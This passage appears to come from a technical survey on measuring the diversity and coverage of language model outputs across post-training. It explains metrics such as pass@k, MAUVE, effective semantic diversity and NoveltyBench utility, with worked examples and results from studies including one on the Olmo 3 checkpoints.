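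Two other papers suggest that the effect depends on the problem. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL helps where the model's most common answer is correct and hurts where a correct answer appears but is not the most common one. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) extends pass@k to agents by also varying the depth of interaction allowed in each attempt. In one category of tasks, the RL-trained agent and the base agent scored about the same at k = 1 (0.33 and 0.36), but the RL-trained agent scored higher at k = 64 because RL had made a small set of hard problems solvable, a gain in coverage that pass@1 did not show.

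Average pass@k can hide gains and losses, since it doesn't change if a model gains ten problems and loses ten others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore recommends reporting how many problems the base model solved that the trained model no longer does. Developers should also count the problems gained. Some gains and losses will be due to chance, so it helps to sample the same checkpoint a second time and count how many problems change status without any training.

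### Coverage in the theory of pretraining

*The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses "coverage" to mean the probability that a pretrained model gives to high-quality answers. If a good answer has a probability of 1 percent, 100 attempts will include it 63 percent of the time, but if its probability is 0.01 percent, they will include it only 1 percent of the time. In the second case, even a perfect judge will rarely have a good answer to select, and RL will rarely have one to reinforce. *The Coverage Principle* argues that coverage in this sense is necessary and sufficient for the success of both post-training and methods that sample many answers and keep the best.

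It also offers an explanation of why pretraining helps. Training a model to predict the next token improves coverage as a side effect. Coverage generalizes to new text faster than prediction loss does, so the loss can be a poor guide to which pretrained model will do well later, and the paper proposes procedures for choosing checkpoints by coverage instead. The theory concerns the model at the start of post-training, but, like Zhang and Ranganath's theorem on variance, it gives a reason to preserve the range of answers in any checkpoint that will be trained further.

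### Precision and recall against human answers

Stories and essays have no answer key, but a developer can compare them with what people wrote for the same prompt. Two texts count as a match if their embeddings are within a chosen distance of each other. Then

precision = share of the model's answers that are close to some human answer

recall = share of the human answers that are close to some model answer

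Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, illustrate recall and precision with uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using the rope as a lash. The model's first two answers match three of the four human answers, so recall is 3/4. Two of the model's three answers match a human answer, so precision is 2/3.

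They applied their two measures, LLM Coverage and In-Boundary Rate, to five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were to think of uses for objects, name unrelated words and write Harry Potter fan fiction. They also scored a second human sample of the same size as the model's. This control matters because people do not fully cover each other's answers either.

| Source of answers | Uses for objects: recall / precision | Unrelated words: recall / precision | Fan fiction: recall / precision |
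|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 21% / 97% | 22% / 99% | 40% / 97% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 50% / 92% | 55% / 97% | 53% / 96% |
| Second human sample | 89% / 90% | 89% / 93% | 89% / 90% |

On average, the models had higher precision than people because their answers stayed in the middle of the human range. A checkpoint whose precision rises above the human level may therefore be losing coverage. Raising the temperature increased recall and lowered precision somewhat, but no model's recall reached the human level.

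Missed answers are not always ones a developer would want. In fan fiction, the passages one model missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter world, which may be a real loss, but they were also more likely to be fragmentary prose. On uses for objects, the models' recall was between 21 and 60 percent of the human level, depending on how generous a matching distance Yang and colleagues chose. Comparisons between checkpoints should keep the distance, the human sample and the number of answers fixed. The study did not compare stages of training, so it does not show how much of the gap post-training caused.

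### MAUVE

MAUVE combines both kinds of mismatch into one number. A program embeds the human and model texts, sorts them into clusters, and finds the share of human texts (P) and of model texts (Q) in each cluster. It then forms mixtures of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and for each λ between 0 and 1 computes the point

( exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)) )

where c is a fixed scaling constant. The first coordinate is low if the model writes texts that people rarely write, and the second is low if people write texts that the model rarely writes. MAUVE is the area under the curve that these points trace. It is 1 if the two distributions are the same and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

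In a controlled test, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Open CDLM* why such a comparison is worth making. They took 512 passages of web text and computed two common scores for generated text. Perplexity measures how hard the text is for another language model to predict, and lower is usually taken as better. Entropy measures how varied the words are within each passage. The researchers then replaced the collection with 512 copies of one carefully chosen passage, and made other changes for comparison.

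| Collection of 512 texts | Perplexity | Word entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real passages | 26.0 | 4.28 | 0.960 |
| One passage, 512 copies | 2.5 | 4.42 | 0.004 |
| 64 passages, 8 copies each | 25.7 | 4.27 | 0.057 |
| Real passages with 13 tokens swapped in the middle | 44.2 | 4.31 | 0.958 |
| Real passages with four blocks reordered | 49.6 | 4.28 | 0.954 |
| Real passages with doubled spaces | 14.3 | 3.19 | 0.073 |

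When every text was the same, perplexity and entropy both improved, but MAUVE fell almost to zero. Perplexity and entropy, like a win rate, are averages over individual texts.

The last three rows show why MAUVE should not be used by itself. It barely changed when the passages contained foreign fragments or had their parts in the wrong order, but it fell sharply when the only change was extra spaces. A checkpoint that starts to format its answers differently could therefore appear to have lost most of its range. Jiang and colleagues built these collections by hand to exaggerate each fault, so the table does not show how MAUVE responds to the smaller changes between two checkpoints.

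If a developer pools one answer to each of many prompts, MAUVE can also fail to detect that answers to the same prompt have become less varied, because the pooled answers still differ from prompt to prompt.

### Dropping a mode or over-representing one

A model can give too few answers from one mode (a common kind of answer, such as a genre) or too many from another, and a simple recall score can miss both faults. Suppose people wrote four romances and four crime stories, and only stories of the same genre count as close. If a model writes seven romances and one crime story, each human story has a model story close to it, so recall is 100 percent.

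*CADMA* (2026), a method for evaluating image generators, deals with this by pairing each real example with a different generated one. In the example, four romances and one crime story are paired, so only five of the eight human stories are covered. The method also computes a dropping score, which is the share of real examples that are unpaired but have a generated example nearby. Its over-representation score is the number of unpaired generated examples close to a real one, divided by the number of real examples.

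| Model's eight stories | Simple recall | Coverage with pairing | Dropping | Over-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 romance, 1 crime | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 4 romance, 1 crime, 3 nonsense | 100% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| 8 romance | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The first two models underproduce crime stories to the same degree, but the first writes extra romances instead while the second writes nonsense, so the remedies would differ. In the third row, crime stories have disappeared, which lowers coverage but leaves the dropping score at 0, because that score counts only kinds of answer that are still present. The terms are not standard. *CADMA* calls over-representation "mode collapse", and some papers use "mode dropping" only when a kind of answer disappears entirely.

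In a test where generated points moved gradually from six artificial clusters into a seventh, the method's coverage score was off by 0.02 on average, compared with 0.20 for the simple version. The tests used points and images, so the method's accuracy on text is unknown.

### When a model is too varied

If the target is the spread of answers in a population, a model's answers can be too narrow or too varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt agree. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. Dividing the model's collision probability by the population's gives a ratio that is above 1 if the model is too narrow and below 1 if it is too varied, which they call over-dispersion.

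Here is an invented survey question with three options.

| Who answers | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Collision probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.38 | 1 |
| Narrow model | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.67 | 1.75 |
| Over-dispersed model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Reversed model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.38 | 1 |

Any diversity measure would rank the over-dispersed model highest, even though that model gives the least popular option too often. The ratio measures only the amount of variety, so a model can have exactly the right amount and still give the wrong answers most often, as the last row shows. The developer should therefore also compare the share of each answer.

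Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, asking each model to answer as a member of a given demographic group. Three models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, they compared the structure of the models' programs with that of accepted human solutions. The median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too narrow. The programs had to be valid Python but did not have to solve the problem, so some of the extra variety may come from wrong solutions.

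They then fine-tuned the models on human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10 percent of 1, and on the programming problems the ratios moved toward 1 from above and below. Small amounts of data could first move a ratio away from 1. The model that had started closest to 1 rose to 2.22 on one survey before it came back toward 1. SFT therefore does not always narrow the range of a model's answers, but these models were trained on answers sampled from the target population. The example answers in ordinary post-training rarely come from such a sample.

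A population's answers are a suitable target when a model is simulating a survey, but not when it is answering a question of fact, because matching people would mean repeating their mistakes as often as they make them. For story prompts, a developer may reasonably want more variety than people show. The developer has to choose the target before judging whether the ratio is good or bad.

### Coverage of viewpoints

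On contested questions, the usual target is a list of positions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a set of answers Overton-pluralistic if it contains every reasonable answer to the question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. A model could reach full coverage by asserting everything imaginable, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity:

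coverage = viewpoints in both the model's answers and the list / viewpoints in the list

validity = viewpoints in both the model's answers and the list / viewpoints in the model's answers

If the list has five viewpoints and the model expresses four, of which three are on the list, coverage is 60 percent and validity is 75 percent.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes OP-Bench, a benchmark of 60 questions that bases the target range for each question on users' free-text opinions. It sorts the users into clusters by opinion. The tested model writes one response to each question, and a judge model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well that response would represent each user. A cluster counts as covered if its average is above 4, and the question's score is the share of clusters covered. For example, if three clusters average 4.6, 4.2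 and 2.8, the score is two thirds.

Every cluster counts equally in this score, whether it has five users or fifty. Because of the cutoff, a cluster with an average of 3.9 also counts the same as one with an average of 1. The ratings are a language model's estimates of what people would feel, so the developer should check a sample of them with real users.

OP-Bench tests whether a single response sets out several views. A model that argues for one view per response but varies the view between requests would score badly on OP-Bench, even if sixteen of its answers together covered the list. The developer can measure coverage across answers by labeling the position each of the sixteen takes and counting the distinct positions. A user who asks only once benefits only from coverage within a single response.

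An answer can sound neutral by avoiding taking sides, yet fail to cover the range of views because it doesn't explain what either side thinks. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that viewpoint coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality.

Deciding what belongs on the list is the hardest part. Whether a viewpoint is "reasonable" is a judgement, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the result depends on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed. A list drawn from American volunteers may omit positions that are ordinary elsewhere. A list of every opinion anyone expressed would include false claims, but requiring majority approval would remove the minority views that the measurement is meant to protect. The paper suggests using a separate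 list for each group instead of one list for everyone. This lets a developer see whose views a checkpoint has stopped expressing. The developer should finalize the lists before the run and publish them, along with who wrote and judged them, so that others can dispute an entry without rejecting the whole score.

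## Counting only variety among good answers

Post-training is meant to remove bad answers, and removing them lowers diversity. Suppose a base model answers a question about time management with three useful tips, an unrelated forum post and a block of computer code. A model that gives only the tips is less diverse but better. A developer who sees diversity halve therefore cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model has lost anything useful. For the same reason, *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) recommends checking that texts meet a basic quality standard before measuring their semantic diversity.

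### The case that little of value disappears

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that two changes explain most of the apparent loss of diversity between answers. Post-training suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful answers. It also makes answers longer, so that one answer contains points that the base model would spread over several.

They tested this on 434 short questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums and other sources. They drew five answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and from its post-trained version, Llama 2 Chat. They measured how similar two answers were by dividing the number of word stems found in both by the number found in either. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

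| Questions | Model | Words per answer | Similarity between answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Llama 2 base | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Controversial | Llama 2 Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| Controversial | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 98 | 0.45 | 4.37 |
| Open-ended | Llama 2 base | 149 | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| Open-ended | Llama 2 Chat | 552 | 0.34 | 4.94 |
| Open-ended | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 355 | 0.36 | 4.90 |

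The next test checked whether the base model gave useful content that the Chat model left out. GPT-4 rated how fully a Chat answer covered a base answer, from 1 if the base answer's information was completely new to 5 if none of it was. Base answers with a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones tended to repeat the Chat answer's content. Lake and colleagues conclude that the Chat model loses little high-quality information.

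They also had GPT-4 label each answer to a controversial question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the Chat model's presented both. If the base model answers five times, with three yeses and two noes, the entropy of its positions is 0.97 bits. If the Chat model presents both sides all five times, its entropy is 0, although a user who reads only one answer learns more from the Chat model.

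Finally, they tried to get the base model to imitate the Chat model without further training, by adding example answers and a summary of the Chat answer to the prompt. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five base answers had a similarity of 0.33 to the Chat answer, almost the same as the 0.34 between two Chat answers. They take this as evidence that post-training selects useful behaviour the base model already has. However, because the prompt summarized the answer to be imitated, the test doesn't measure how often the base model would write such an answer without being told its content.

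### How far the argument reaches

The argument is convincing for questions that a longer answer can settle. Someone who asks whether to rent or buy a home is better off with one answer that weighs both options than with a one-sided answer picked at random. The developer can check whether the model weighs both by measuring coverage within a single response.

When a user asks for one thing, such as a short story, a riddle or a name for a cat, a model cannot make up for less variety between answers by writing longer ones. Gathering views into one answer also does not help when many people ask the same question and all receive the same points in the same order.

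Lake and colleagues' own figures also show that length is not the whole explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, yet more similar to one another. The two models differ in many other ways, but answers can evidently be similar without being long.

The coverage test would also usually miss the loss of a rare but useful answer, because five draws include an answer with a probability of 5 percent only 23 percent of the time. A second version of the test measured coverage by shared word stems, which penalizes short answers. If a base answer has 20 different stems and a Chat answer contains all of them among its 200, the overlap is only 0.10, although nothing is missing. Short answers are also often less helpful, so length alone would make low coverage and low helpfulness go together. GPT-4's coverage ratings do not have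 this fault and showed the same pattern, but they depend on what GPT-4 rates as helpful.

Lake and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only English question answering and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found no sign that post-training systematically suppressed particular viewpoints, but they warn that the base model may already lack some. Their results make it plausible that diversity falls because post-training removes errors, but a developer has to test that explanation on the checkpoint and prompts in question.

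### Separating errors from good answers

The most direct test is to compute diversity twice, once over all the answers to a prompt and once over only the acceptable ones. Karouzos and colleagues do this with the mean pairwise embedding distance on tasks with checkable answers:

variety due to errors = diversity of all answers − diversity of correct answers

If diversity falls across all answers but not among correct ones, the fall comes from removing errors. If diversity among correct answers falls too, the model has narrowed its range of good answers.

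Suppose a developer draws 16 answers to a mathematics problem that has three solution methods, A, B and C. Eight answers are correct before training and fifteen after. The table shows two checkpoints that training could produce. The diversity score is the share of answer pairs that differ. Two correct answers differ if they use different methods, and a wrong answer counts as different from every other answer.

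| Checkpoint | Correct answers by method (A, B, C) | Wrong answers | Diversity, all 16 | Diversity, correct only | Due to errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4, 3, 1 | 8 | 92.5% | 67.9% | 24.6 points |
| After, narrow | 12, 3, 0 | 1 | 42.5% | 34.3% | 8.2 points |
| After, broad | 7, 6, 2 | 1 | 69.2% | 64.8% | 4.4 points |

In the first row, the 16 answers form 120 pairs. Six pairs share method A and three share method B, so the other 111 differ in method. The eight correct answers form 28 pairs, of which 19 differ in method.

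The two trained checkpoints are equally accurate, and both have lost diversity overall. In the narrow one, diversity falls by 50 points over all answers and by 33.6 points among correct answers, so about two thirds of the loss remains after removing the errors. In the broad one, it falls by 23.3 and 3.1 points, so only 13 percent of the loss remains. Karouzos and colleagues made this calculation for Olmo 3 and found that the remaining share varied widely across tasks.

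The part of measured diversity due to errors can be negative. If all the wrong answers repeat one mistake, they are more alike than the correct ones, and removing them raises diversity. The measurement is also only as reliable as the test of correctness. Faulty reasoning can produce the right final number, so what looks like an extra method may be a lucky guess.

### Matching the number of correct answers

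The earlier checkpoint usually has fewer correct answers, which distorts any measure that grows with sample size. The eight correct answers from before training and the broad checkpoint's fifteen both include all three methods, but fifteen answers have more chances to include a rare one. Random sets of eight from those fifteen contain 2.8 methods on average, because one set in five misses method C. The average for the narrow checkpoint is 1.9.

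The developer can match counts by scoring random subsets of the larger group of correct answers on each prompt. Or they can keep sampling from both checkpoints until each has, say, fifteen correct answers, which takes about 30 attempts for a model that is right half the time. This second method takes more compute but uses all the correct answers from the later checkpoint.

Unless checkpoints are compared on the same number of correct answers, counts of distinct answers and Vendi Scores make the later checkpoint look too varied, which can hide real narrowing. Karouzos and colleagues compute Vendi Scores on all the correct answers, about 8.5 of 16 for the base model and 15 of 16 for the final reasoning model on school mathematics problems. They found that correct answers became more alike even though the larger set favors a higher score for the final model, so the true narrowing is probably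 somewhat larger than they measured.

Averages over pairs do not have this bias on a single prompt, but they require at least two correct answers. If each checkpoint's average covers every prompt where that checkpoint has two correct answers, the later checkpoint's average will include harder problems that the earlier one rarely solved. Those problems may allow more or fewer methods than the rest, so the developer should compare only prompts where both checkpoints have at least two correct answers, and report how many prompts this excludes.

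The same problem can affect the comparison between all answers and correct ones. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Karouzos and colleagues report that the DPO version of the non-reasoning model has a diversity of 0.068 over all answers and 0.168 over correct answers. Repeated mistakes could explain the gap, but it could also come from a difference in prompts, because the average for correct answers leaves out prompts with fewer than two correct answers.

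### What makes an answer good, and what makes it different

Most prompts have no answer key, so the developer needs another way to decide which answers are good enough and which of those differ from each other. Jain and colleagues' categories help the developer decide which answers differ.

| Prompt | Good enough | Difference that counts |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem | The result is correct | Method of solution |
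| Any capital city in Africa | The city qualifies | The city named |
| An open-ended programming task | The program runs | What the program computes |
| A riddle or a story | A rating above a fixed cutoff | Idea or plot |
| A contested policy | Relevant and factually accurate | Position taken |

A developer who applied the last row's test to the first row would count wrong results as valuable disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues, citing Jain and colleagues, add that current methods cannot selectively preserve diversity on the tasks where it helps. A drop in a single diversity score over all tasks may therefore combine beneficial losses on some tasks with harmful losses on others.

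For stories and advice, a judge can rate each answer separately, and the developer keeps those above a cutoff. The cutoff has to stay the same for every checkpoint. If the developer kept the best half of each checkpoint's answers, the standard would rise as the model improved. A very high cutoff may admit only the style the judge rates highest and exclude other good answers, so the calculation is worth repeating with a lower one.

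### Effective semantic diversity

Some measures combine quality and variety in one score. Shypula and colleagues define effective semantic diversity as the number of different good answers divided by the number of answers drawn. This is the product of two shares:

score = (good answers / all answers) × (different good answers / good answers)

Preference tuning can reduce variety among good answers and still raise the score, because the score is the share of answers that are good multiplied by the share of good answers that are distinct. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs and ten run, nine of which do different things. A preference-tuned model also writes 32 and twenty run, fourteen of which do different things. The share of working programs that are distinct falls from 90 to 70 percent, but the score rises from 28 to 44 percent.

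Shypula and colleagues tested models on 108 programming tasks that describe the input but leave the program's purpose open. They sampled 32 programs per task and ran each on the same test inputs. A program counted as good if it ran without errors and always returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on every test input. This method doesn't need a language model as judge, but its standard for a good program is low. A program that always returns 1 and one that always returns 2 would count as two different good answers.

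The RL-trained models scored 2.49 standard deviations higher than their SFT counterparts on effective semantic diversity, and 2.29 lower on embedding diversity. DPO's advantage over SFT was much smaller and could have been due to chance. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models, but the increase in working programs more than offset the repetition.

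GPT-4.1-mini rated the quality of answers to 100 story prompts and judged how dissimilar the answers were. The score for two answers was the product of their quality ratings and their dissimilarity. The scores for Tülu 3 70B show the trade-off. The base model is Llama 3.1 70B, and all figures are out of 100.

| Stage | Quality | Dissimilarity | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
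| After SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| After DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| After RL | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

In this case the score is highest after SFT. Shypula and colleagues nevertheless report that preference tuning gives a large gain in effective diversity over SFT in creative writing. In their appendix, the scores averaged over four model pairs and three prompt formats are 16.9 for both SFT and DPO models, and 9.1 for base models. These scores support the claim that post-trained models produce more good, varied stories than base models, but not that preference tuning improves on SFT.

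Shypula and colleagues' pairwise formula for programs has a separate problem when applied to the full sample, because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. If eight of 16 programs work and all eight are identical, 53 percent of pairs count as different. If 15 work and are identical, only 12.5 percent do. A model could then lower its score just by fixing its errors. Counting only pairs in which both programs work removes this effect. The simple count, which they mostly used, avoids this problem.

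The combined score is the right one for someone who draws a fixed number of answers and can easily discard the bad ones, such as a researcher generating test programs. Someone choosing a checkpoint learns more from seeing the score's two factors, quality and variety, separately, because a rise in quality can hide a loss of variety in the combined score, just as it can in a win rate.

### NoveltyBench and the user who asks again

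In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 hand-written ones that ask for random choices, facts with several valid answers, creative writing or opinions. A small classifier sorts ten answers per prompt into groups, and the number of groups is the distinct-answer count. The classifier agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 test pairs, so the count is better suited to comparing models than to measuring how many ideas a model has.

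Their second measure, utility, adds quality by imagining a user who reads one answer and then asks for another with probability p, the user's patience. An answer that repeats an earlier one is worth nothing. For k answers,

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

The benchmark sets p at 0.8 and rates quality from 1 to 10 with a reward model. Suppose all ten answers have a quality of 8. If every answer is new, utility is 8. If only the first is new, it is 1.8. Three new answers give a utility of 4.1 in positions 1, 2 and 4, but 2.8 in positions 1, 5 and 9, because many users would have stopped before reaching the later ones.

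At p = 0, only the quality of the first answer counts, as in an ordinary win rate. The choice of patience therefore reflects how much a developer values variety. At p = 0.8, a user reads about 4.5 of the ten answers on average. If only one user in ten asks for another answer in records of real use, p should be 0.1, and the first answer carries 90 percent of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 at temperature 1, including these:

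| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Models rank differently when quality is counted as well as variety. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, which gave fewer than half as many. But another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had the highest utility. Within a family, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The eight human answers to each hand-written prompt were more diverse than most models' answers, even though all the writers worked or studied at the same institution. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of post-training, because the finished models differ in size, data and training.

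Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, used NoveltyBench's method to compare Llama 3 8B before and after post-training. The number of distinct answers out of ten fell from 8.13 to 2.58, while average quality rose from 1.28 to 7.62. If those ratings use the benchmark's scale of 1 to 10, an average of 1.28 means that at most 7 percent of the base model's answers could have scored 5 or more, which is fewer than one in ten. The post-trained model therefore almost certainly gave more distinct answers of that quality, even though it gave about two thirds fewer distinct answers overall.

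Wang and colleagues vary a setting such as temperature, plot quality against diversity at each value, and compare the resulting curves rather than merging the two measures into one number. A developer can compare two checkpoints the same way. If one is more diverse at every level of quality, it is better no matter how much the developer values variety. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the quality the product needs.

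### Comparing several answers at a time

In a best-of-k comparison, each model gives k answers to a prompt, a judge picks the best from each side, and the two winners compete. Suppose one model always writes answers of quality 7, while another writes answers of quality 5 and 9 equally often. With one answer each, the models win equally often. With four answers each, the second model wins 94 percent of the time, because all four of its answers have quality 5 only one time in sixteen.

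The gain from best-of-k sampling comes from differences in quality, not in kind. If sixteen stories have different plots but are equally good, the best is no better than any other. Pass@k, which is best-of-k with a right-or-wrong test instead of a judge, also gives no credit for a second correct method.

Best-of-k can reward a model for giving different kinds of answer if the judges have different tastes. Suppose readers divide equally among four genres and each wants a story in their favourite. If each reader receives one story, a model that writes only horror satisfies 25 percent of them, and so does a model that picks a genre at random. If each receives four stories, the horror model still satisfies 25 percent, while the random one satisfies 68 percent. To measure this difference, the developer needs real readers or simulated ones whose preferences match those of real users.

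Judging whole sets is more direct. The judge compares four answers from each model and picks the set that would better serve a user who wanted four options. Sixteen answers to a prompt make four separate sets, so no further sampling is needed. The four answers in a set must come from separate requests, not from a list in one reply.

The judge's instructions have to state what the user wants, because a judge told only to pick the better set may average the quality of the answers and ignore repetition. The order of the sets can also affect the verdict. In a test by Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, GPT-4o was biased towards the second set. The developer should therefore present each pair in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as ties.

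A few constructed cases can test the judge before the run. It should prefer four good stories with different plots to one of those stories repeated four times, and it should reject a set whose only extra variety is a page of nonsense. Between those extremes, the amount of quality given up for another kind of answer is left to the judge, and a different judge may accept a larger or smaller loss. Sets that add one more plot at a known loss of quality can be used to measure how much loss the judge accepts.

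## What the measures found while win rates rose

In an early study from 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared quality and diversity on the same models. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with SFT alone or with SFT followed by RLHF, and had a judge compare the results with reference summaries. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on texts unlike the training data, but their summaries were less varied, both for a single post and across different posts.

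The second loss, in diversity across prompts, is harder to explain as an improvement. A model that had learned to pick out the main point of each post would write similar summaries of the same post, but its summaries of different posts would still differ because their main points differ. The loss across prompts suggests that the model had partly settled into one style regardless of the input.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

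That comparison covers a single step of training. In April 2026, Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage, drawing 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. Their 13 checkpoints are the base model and three lines of training that descend from it:

- Think, the reasoning model, has a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RL. Its SFT data are about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
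- Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning, goes through the same three stages. Its SFT starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and uses about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six checkpoints come from RL on the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture.

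The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came in SFT, while Instruct also lost a good deal in DPO. But Instruct's −38 percent combines two rounds of SFT, Think's and then its own, and the second restored some of the diversity that the first had removed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery to the wider range of sources, but they acknowledge that retraining a narrowed model could also have had an effect.

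The same RL method raised diversity slightly in Think and lowered it in Instruct. The paper's explanation is that Think had little diversity left to lose. Changes on individual tasks were sometimes much larger than the averages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Instruct regained 21 percent of the base model's diversity during DPO and then lost 37 percent during RL.

RL-Zero's 93 percent is a weaker argument for skipping SFT and DPO than it looks, because most of these models had not improved much. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. A model that training has barely changed will naturally keep its diversity. Diversity also depended somewhat on the kind of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of the base model's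 diversity on average, and the one rewarded for code kept 88 percent.

One RL-Zero model, trained in a longer run with code rewards, improved from 1.6 to 66.5 percent pass@1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Its embedding distance over all answers was 0.44, slightly above the base model's 0.41. This overall figure hid a drop in diversity among correct programs, where the distance was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

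### Creative writing

Stories are the clearest case of win rates rising while diversity falls, because a user who asks for another story usually wants a different one. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 story prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini compare each checkpoint's stories with the base model's, presenting each pair in both orders.

| Checkpoint | Win rate over base | Embedding distance | Vendi Score | Lexical diversity (EAD) |
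|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 |
| Think, after SFT | 96.8% | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 |
| Think, after DPO | 98.0% | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| Think, after RL | 97.3% | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 93.1% | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 96.9% | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 |
| Instruct, after RL | 97.3% | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| RL-Zero, six models | 49–55% | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 |

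Both finished models beat the base model 97.3 percent of the time. Sixteen of their stories contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9 for the base model at matched sampling settings. The base model's figure was 7.9 at its recommended settings, so the matched comparison, if anything, understates the drop.

Think's lexical diversity score on the stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so a developer who had measured nothing else would have concluded that the stories were becoming more varied. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the trained models use varied wording to express much the same content. Some of the rise could also come from stories that stopped repeating their own sentences. EAD pools the words of all sixteen answers, so it falls when a single answer repeats itself. Base models are prone to such loops, which may have lowered the starting score.

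The study did not test whether each story was good, so it cannot show how much of the lost variety in stories was worth having. Some of the base model's 6.9 effective answers were probably not stories at all, which fits the judge's near-unanimous verdict. Such failures are a weaker explanation for the variety lost in later stages. Instruct's SFT checkpoint already won 93 percent of comparisons, so few of its answers can have been that bad, yet Instruct's Vendi Score fell from 3.2 to 2.6 over the next two stages.

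The win rate was also too close to 100 percent to show much further change. If each of the 500 prompts gives one verdict, a win rate near 97 percent has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Between SFT and the end of RL, Think's win rate rose by 0.5 points while its embedding distance fell by 17 percent. A developer comparing the two checkpoints by their win rates against the base model would have seen a tie. A stronger comparison model would separate them better on quality, but not on variety.

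Karouzos and colleagues present the judge's results as supplementary because language models are known to be unreliable judges of creative writing. The claim that the stories improved depends on the judge, but the fall in diversity does not.

### Win rate and diversity on the other judged tasks

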